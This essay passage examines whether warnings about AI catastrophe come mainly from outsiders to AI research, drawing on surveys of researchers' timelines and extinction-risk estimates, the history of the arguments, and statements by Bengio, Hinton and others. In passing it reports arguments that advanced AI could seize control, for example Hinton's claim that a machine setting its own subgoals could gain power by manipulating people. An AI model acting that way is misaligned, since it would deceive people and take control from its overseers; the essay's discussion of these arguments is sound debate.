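Dafoe and Russell used the historical example of Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time. On 11 September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". By the usual account, the physicist Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

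Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he meant experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce energy. Protons have a positive charge, so atomic nuclei repel them. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which have no charge. If each neutron sets off a reaction that releases two more, one neutron becomes about 10^24 after 80 rounds of doubling. Rutherford's correct judgement about one method did not show whether other methods would work, and reading "no path" as a forecast has the same problem.

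Rutherford's remark shows that the best expert in a field can dismiss something shortly before someone has the crucial idea. But people remember it because it turned out to be wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Predictions since the 1950s that fusion power stations were not close, for example, have all been right. To estimate how far to trust such dismissals, one would have to collect the correct ones too.

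Rutherford may not have been mistaken. According to Backreaction, the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford privately foresaw a terrible weapon and played down the prospect to delay it. If Jenkin is right, the case shows that experts' public statements are not a reliable guide to what they fear.

The atomic bomb did not arrive suddenly either. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the chain reaction needed fission, the splitting of a nucleus by a neutron, which Otto Hahn discovered only in December 1938. Three other physicists then independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, and by the end of April 1939 Germany was starting a secret project. The world therefore had more than six years' warning before the first bombs, but governments used much of that time to build them.

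Szilard achieved little with his head start. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace, who found that his secret patent of 1934 neither kept the idea quiet nor interested the military. He later persuaded other scientists to withhold results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. Withholding results probably slowed the German project, but it was far behind for other reasons.

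### The case for waiting

Early work can even do harm. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad he had not searched for the chain reaction while in Britain, because success there might have given Germany the bomb first.

Early safety work can also focus on the wrong kind of machine. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, 40 per cent of respondents chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. A safety programme based on that vote might have spent years on systems nobody built. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to look beyond it.

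Etzioni also objected, as did Calo, that worrying about distant dangers distracts people from present ones, such as unfair decisions about prison sentences and credit. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington was still making this argument in September 2026. In FOX 13 Seattle's *UW professor says real risk of artificial intelligence may already be here*, he calls human extinction far-fetched and points to companies and colleges that use poorly tested AI to screen applicants.

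These are good reasons to limit early spending, but little was being spent on AI safety in 2016. Musk had pledged $10 million for safety research in 2015, by which time IBM alone had committed more than $1 billion to its Watson system. Bostrom feared the opposite distraction, that concern about privacy and driverless cars would displace concern about the longer term. Neither side had measured whether attention to one problem reduced attention to the other.

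Etzioni also compared planning for very unlikely disasters to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. The comparison would work if the chance of catastrophe were tiny, but the most-cited researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050 and an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if such machines exist. Multiplying these gives about 4 per cent, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

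The case for waiting is stronger for expensive or drastic measures than for research. Slowing the whole industry, as Amodei proposes, would delay real benefits, and strict rules could leave AI in the hands of a few large companies. LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Measures on that scale are hard to justify if the danger is 50 years away, so the date matters much more when considering them than it did for the modest research Dafoe and Russell were defending.

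## What large surveys of AI researchers have found

Etzioni asked 193 people when superintelligence would arrive but didn't ask about danger. In the same year AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, began surveying many more researchers about both, and it has since repeated the survey with nearly identical questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 round was probably the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

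AI Impacts emails people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, so the respondents have done the kind of work that Calo thought the people giving warnings had not done. It asks some of them when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as unaided machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when they expect "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

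The table combines the group's figures with the size of the 2016 sample, as given by Slate Star Codex.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2016 | June to August | October |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
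| Median chance that HLMI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier over the next 14 months or so, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this doesn't explain the change, because authors from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

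AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had still not posted them on its blog in January 2026. The latest published answers are from 2023, before the first reasoning models and long before the mathematical results of 2026. Researchers would probably give earlier dates today, since the forecast had already moved 13 years earlier over 14 months that included ChatGPT's release.

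A newer panel's forecasts give some reason to doubt that the change has been dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement by 2050. The institute's standard is easier to meet than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machines to cost up to five times as much as people. But most of the panel may not agree that AGI exists until some time after it has been built.

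### How the question changes the date

In 2023 the same survey's forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that could do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, could do the surgeon's job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to questions. With hundreds of people in each group, the groups' average opinions should have been nearly the same, so the difference in their answers must come from the questions.

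AI Impacts also asked for forecasts in two ways. It gave half the respondents a probability and asked how many years it would take to reach it, and gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw data to publish the median answer to each version.

| Question in October 2023 | Median answer |
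|---|---|
| How many years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | 20 years (2043) |
| What is the chance that they can do every task within 40 years? | 50% (by 2063) |
| How many years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation? | 70 years (2093) |
| What is the chance that they can do every occupation within 50 years? | 10% (by 2073) |

The even-chance date is therefore 2043 on the first version and some time well after 2073 on the last. (Averages of the raw answers are useless here. AI Impacts entered "never" as 100 million years, which makes the average answer to the third question about 784,000 years.)

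Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations, but they point out two differences besides the wording. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. The second difference seems more important, since anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will hesitate to say that machines will soon do them all. Nobody has tested this by changing the order of the questions.

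Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations and got a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. His calculation takes the median of the respondents' forecasts, whereas AI Impacts averaged them, and he has very little confidence in that step. Individual forecasts for 2048 varied widely, with a quarter of respondents giving a chance below 1 per cent and another quarter giving more than 60 per cent. He also found that people had reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, so most readers of the news would have seen only the earlier date.

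So 2047 and 2116 are both poor summaries of what researchers believed. The change between rounds is more informative, because AI Impacts asked the same questions each time and both dates moved closer in the 2023 round.

The people surveyed may also differ from other good judges of the subject, since people who expect little from AI seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

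### The chance of an outcome as bad as extinction

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about catastrophe in four ways. Nearly all respondents got the first question in the table below, and each respondent also got one of the other three. The wordings and averages in the table come from the survey.

| Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If HLMI exists at some point, how likely is a long-run impact that is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 5% | 9% | 38% |
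| How likely are AI advances to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| How likely is the same outcome because people cannot control advanced AI? | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause the same outcome within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The last column shows the often-quoted range of 38 to 51 per cent. Sixty-eight per cent of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

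The answers are not fully consistent. The third question got a higher figure than the second, but its figure should be the same or lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Spelling out a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The figures are therefore rough, and small differences between them mean little.

Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and the figure would also cover a world in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

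Other research teams got lower figures or asked quite different questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, some of whom had also taken part in 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people contacted replied, and the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2 per cent chance. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, in which 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 per cent of the field took part.

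### Dietterich's objection and the reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to those could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

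Grace replied that the public needs to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't address the complaint about how she asked it.

The results contradict part of that complaint. Only the first question in the table includes the assumption that HLMI will exist, and a larger share of respondents gave at least 10 per cent on each of the other three. So the assumption did not produce the high figures. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and the inconsistency over loss of control supports it.

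Asking for a percentage may also inflate the answer. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace argues that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Both points are reasonable, but the sure test would be to give AI researchers the same examples.

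The other common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has received money from funders who are concerned about existential risk, and 85 per cent of the researchers it contacted in 2023 did not take part. Grace has a fairly strong defence. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts offered respondents $50, and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5 per cent.

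Seniority made little difference. Of all respondents, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. The figure was 59 per cent among those with more than 1,000 citations and 48 per cent among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more.

About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts emailed did not respond. Even if all of them would have put the chance of catastrophe at zero, about 1,560 published researchers, or roughly one in twelve of those contacted, would still have put it at 5 per cent or more. This does not measure how many of them warn the public, but it does show that the worry is not confined to people who have never worked in AI.

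Another result from the same survey helps Calo's argument. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many researchers shared the view that Calo attributed to "some", even though their colleagues, and perhaps they themselves, put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent or more.

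### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

In March 2025 AAAI (2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel its president had convened. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to van der Weij, who summarised the report on the forum LessWrong, 67 per cent of respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies.

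This is the best survey evidence for Calo's view of the methods, and the respondents had seen ChatGPT. But it doesn't show that they thought AGI was far away. Someone could say that scaling alone was unlikely to work and still expect AGI by 2035, after researchers had added a good form of long-term memory to language models. The strongest version of "no path" also rules out reaching AGI by extending current methods, and the panel didn't ask about that.

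*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a statement closer to that version. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked people how far they agreed with nine statements.

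| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

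Academics and people in industry were about equally doubtful about existing paradigms, so the AAAI survey's large share of academics probably doesn't fully explain its result. But both surveys took place before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026, so respondents were judging the "current" methods of that time.

The second and last rows of the table add up to 119 per cent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Perhaps they were thinking of nearer dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon. Or they may have felt that specialists should think about a problem other people can ignore for now.

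### What the least worried researchers knew

Calo said that people fear AI because they don't know AI research. Field's survey is one of the few attempts to compare researchers' knowledge with their worries, and he concluded nearly the opposite, that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety.

Respondents to one survey said how well they knew four terms from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew little or nothing about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term well or fairly well.

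The correlations between knowing these terms and dismissing the risk are weak, running from about −0.1 to −0.3 on a scale where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. At −0.3, differences in knowledge account for about 9 per cent of the variation in opinion.

Ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They knew the terms and had probably chosen their work because they were worried. In a sample this small, ten such people could produce much of a correlation this weak, so the result may be weak evidence about other researchers. Even without them, the survey could not show whether reading about safety causes worry or results from it.

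Field's data also contain some support for Calo. Besides the safety terms, Field asked about standard technical ideas, including Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool. People who knew that tool well were more likely to agree that AGI was too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. That link is modest, about as strong as the links between knowing more about the safety arguments and worrying more.

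Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21 per cent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, and this is the figure from the study that people are most likely to repeat. In his results, 21 per cent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. The other 63 per cent had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it.

### A top worry and a probability

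O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, set out to avoid forecasts. The University College London team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, while the replies they analysed make up 4.3 per cent of the invitations.

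They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The team concludes that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future.

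The 3 per cent figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew the categories. Alignment and control, which means keeping AI systems to human values and under human control, was a separate category with 4.0 per cent. Advanced AI had 2.0 per cent, unspecified safety fears 1.6 and human disempowerment 1.0. These five categories cover at most 12 per cent of the answers, since one answer could fall into several. But other categories could be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

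With either grouping, few researchers name an AI catastrophe as their greatest worry, but the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave it a 5 per cent chance. Both findings can be true of the same people. Imagine 100 researchers who each think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90 per cent chance that it will flood elections with lies. All of them would give extinction a 5 per cent chance if asked, but when asked for their greatest worry, 97 might name something they expect to see within a few years and only three might name extinction.

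In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came top, with 86 per cent calling for substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues also ranked the problems by the share calling for extreme concern, and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because people had set its goals wrongly came only seventh. The same researchers gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

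It is questionable whether people who really believed in a 5 per cent chance of extinction would worry more about anything else. Five per cent of the world's population is about 400 million people. Slate Star Codex noticed this tension in the 2016 results and suggested that researchers had accepted the arguments without feeling the concern that ought to follow. Alternatively, 5 per cent may be what many people write when they can't rule something out. If so, they don't dismiss the danger, but the figure is too rough for exact calculations.

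O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, while 24 per cent disagreed. They gave no definition of AGI and no date for it, so this doesn't conflict with the AAAI result. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of only 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable, and of 1 per cent of those who did not.

### Calo's "hundreds of years"

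Calo wrote in 2017 that the mainstream of the field thought people were hundreds of years from knowing how to build a machine that could intend harm. The first AI Impacts survey had come out that May, about three months before his draft. Its respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2061, 45 years after the fieldwork. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had said 2050 for a lower standard, and respondents to Walsh's survey in early 2017 said 2061.

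The answers to the occupations question support Calo best, because their date of 2136 was 120 years away. But the same respondents saw a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, which is a very different view from "hundreds of years".

Some researchers held the opinion that Calo described, and some still held it after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, researchers were asked how long it would be until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation, and at least 15 per cent of those asked answered 200 years or more. They were a minority, even though this wording of the question produced the latest dates.

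None of these surveys included a question about when a machine could form an intent to do harm, so a defender of Calo could say that they missed his point. The closest was a 2023 question about traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Of the 11 traits, "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. This suggests doubt about dangerous machines within 20 years, but it is far from a consensus that they are centuries away.

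The 2016 survey better shows what mainstream researchers thought about the danger when Calo was writing. AI Impacts showed researchers Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Seventy per cent thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only about 8 per cent thought that problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. By 2023 those figures had risen to 86 and 31 per cent.

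## Who has issued the warnings

A researcher who answers "5 per cent" in a survey may never mention the subject in public. Calo's claim was about public warnings, and it may be true of only some of the people behind them. So it helps to ask separately who first made the arguments, who built and funded a movement around them, who signs the public statements, and who gets the attention.

### Who first made the arguments

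The earliest warnings came from people who helped invent computing. By 1948 Alan Turing had described how to train a network of simple neuron-like units, and he wrote a chess program before any machine could run it. In a 1951 talk, which Slate Star Codex quotes, he reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and said, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

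Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his 1960 essay on machines that "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". One example was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they wanted, because they might not be able to intervene in time to correct it. Samuel published a rebuttal a few months later, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its program. Samuel, who had built the system, was therefore calmer than Wiener, who had studied it from a nearby field, as Calo would have predicted. But Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will, since a program can carry out a badly chosen purpose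 exactly as written.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one before 2000.

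The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to revive these arguments, fit Calo's description better. Yudkowsky left school at about 14 and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded the institute that became MIRI. Its first aim was to build a superhuman AI, and he decided only later that such a machine would be dangerous by default. Since then he has mostly done theoretical research on how an ideal machine would reason and choose. Whether that counts as work in AI depends on the definition, but he has not helped build the systems that now lead the field.

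An insider supplied an important part of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Steve Omohundro, who had been a computer science professor at Illinois and worked on machine vision and lip-reading robots, argued in 2008 for what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence, including a drive to acquire resources. People who knew the machines well made the central arguments first, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky then developed them and brought them to a much larger audience.

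### Who built the movement and paid for it

Calo's claim is strongest when applied to the organised movement. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a community that has grown since the early 2000s around a few connected ideas. Effective altruism is the attempt to work out, from evidence and reasoning, how to do the most good. Longtermism gives great weight to people who will live in the far future. Anyone who accepts both has a strong reason to care about extinction, which would prevent all those future lives, even if they don't know how to train a neural network.

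The team studied web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a university society and reads *Superintelligence* there. The student decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Later, the student notices that the community has also been shaping what journalists and politicians think about AI.

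Much of the money came from outside the field too. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and Bostrom's Oxford institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, so Musk's $10 million for research grants was a large addition. The largest funder since then has been Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund added large sums, until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that November.

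The student in the example would count as an insider by any test of work experience, but was worried before gaining any. If many of the insiders who now give warnings took this route, their experience did not cause their worry, and their job titles add less weight to their warnings than they seem to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to raise a related concern, that a close-knit group relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike while having a large influence on policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that worried researchers avoided some of academia's faults by building their own institutions outside the universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

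Ahmed and colleagues explain how a belief spread, but that doesn't show the belief is false. They also chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that this one is unusually closed. A student who learns from professors that superintelligence is a silly subject also forms an opinion before having the experience to judge it.

### Worried researchers before 2017

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, published a list in May 2015 to show that eminent AI researchers took the subject seriously. To qualify, someone had to work in AI, be either a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a large company, and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Besides Turing and Good, he named ten people, including Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton, Omohundro and Shane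 Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

The "and/or" allowed the list to include people who weren't afraid. Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said only that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. So not all ten people on the list were giving anything like a warning. A list of names from one side can refute the claim that no real expert was worried, but Calo had said only that there were a "handful", which is consistent with the list.

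Alexander's description of what the two sides believed is more damaging to Calo. He wrote that sceptics kept saying that human-level intelligence was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be foolish. He agreed, and added that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too, but that they wanted a few talented people to start early on a problem that might take a long time. If he was right, ignorance of how far the field had to go cannot explain their concern. However, he sympathised with the movement and may have made it sound more uniform than it was. Legg, for example, expected machines to pass human level in the mid-2020s.

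The Asilomar conference of January 2017 produced 23 principles for AI, which several thousand AI researchers signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). Only one principle mentions existential risk, and it calls for precautions in proportion to the expected impact. Someone who thought the impact close to zero could have signed it, so the signatures don't necessarily amount to a mass warning from insiders.

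### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn the public. If Calo's explanation were right, they should have been among the last people to become alarmed.

When Bengio complained about fear-mongering in 2015, Popular Science reported that he also feared it would drive away investors and students and might lead people who believed the claims to attack researchers. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay on his website, explains how his views changed. He writes that he read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the control of AI and followed its arguments, but they did not change the direction of his work. Human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away", and he assumed it would work quite differently from existing systems, which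 made it hard to design safety measures in advance. Calo's reasoning was similar.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. But within a month or two he concluded that the best systems had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that this ability needed ingredients that existing systems lacked, but he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing, training and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about safety and decided that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

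Bengio therefore stopped believing that machine learning was far from general intelligence, and then became worried. He may have been too impressed by fluent text, the error Brooks warned about, but he knew of the methods' failures and had started by looking for them.

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told the US Senate that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all come to expect machines to reach human levels of broad competence sooner than they had previously thought. LeCun remained unworried, so a shorter timeline was not enough by itself to cause alarm.

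Bengio also gives a psychological reason for his earlier calm. It is painful to think that one's life's work might do great harm, and he says he had been avoiding the thought. He accepts that he is probably biased now too. His essay doesn't show how many other researchers felt the same, but it weakens the assumption that experts were calm only because they knew the facts.

Hinton told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but changed his mind because language models seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain.

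He was also struck by how easily neural networks can share knowledge. Identical copies of a network can learn from different data on different machines and then combine what they have learned, whereas people have to explain things to one another. Bengio's essay gives the speed of human speech as 39 bits a second. At that rate, passing on the contents of a model with a trillion connections, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13,000 years. A link between computers that carries 100 billion bits a second could transfer them in under three minutes.

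The rest of Hinton's argument is that someone will let machines set their own subgoals, and that a machine will find that more control helps with almost anything else it is trying to do. If it is much cleverer than people, he argues, it can get that control by manipulating them. Hinton's experience makes him an authority on how networks learn and share what they know. His Turing Award adds much less weight to his argument about how a machine with subgoals would probably behave, which repeats the case that Omohundro and Bostrom had already made.

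Geoffrey Hinton was already pessimistic about the outcome of AI in 2015, so that opinion had changed less than his timeline. He left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports, to speak more freely about the dangers.

### Who signed the public statements

That same month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI executives, researchers and engineers had signed it at launch, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*.

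In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

| | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
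| AI researchers among the first ten names | 7 | 3 |
| Who they are | Hinton, Bengio, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Ilya Sutskever | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | Signed | Did not sign |

The 2023 count uses the labels in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which sorts signers into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". By these labels, 29 of the first 50 names are AI scientists. Some of the labels are debatable. A philosopher of AI is listed as a scientist, while Altman and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, are listed as "other" figures. The 2025 statement had no such labels, so the 2025 count includes people whose careers have mainly been in AI research. The organisers chose the order of names on both lists, and neither list is a sample of the field.

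The people who signed in 2023 included some who wrote the standard textbooks covering the three techniques on Calo's list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two people who wrote the textbook on AI, which covers search, two who wrote the one on deep learning, and one who wrote the one on reinforcement learning. It also lists David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT. By then it was no longer true, if it ever had been, that the warnings came almost exclusively from people who had never worked in AI.

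The organisers of the 2025 list wanted political breadth, which helps explain why researchers made up a smaller share of the names at the top. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names evangelical leaders, actors and a retired admiral among the supporters. The demand was also much harder for company leaders to accept. Neither Altman nor Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman had signed, although both had signed in 2023 (Euronews, 2025). But researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign. The smaller share of researchers at the top therefore does not mean that insiders had become less worried.

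On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The main requirement for the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

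The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Altman and Brockman give no figure at which anyone would have to stop, so it is hard to tell how much the proposal would restrain OpenAI. They do write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2017 such a statement would more probably have come from Bostrom than from the head of a leading AI company.

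### Who gets the attention

Calo formed his impression of who was giving warnings at a time when the press favored celebrities. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Ten years later, Bloomberg Government's headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) still put the prince first. Anyone who counted names in headlines would overestimate the share of outsiders among those giving warnings.

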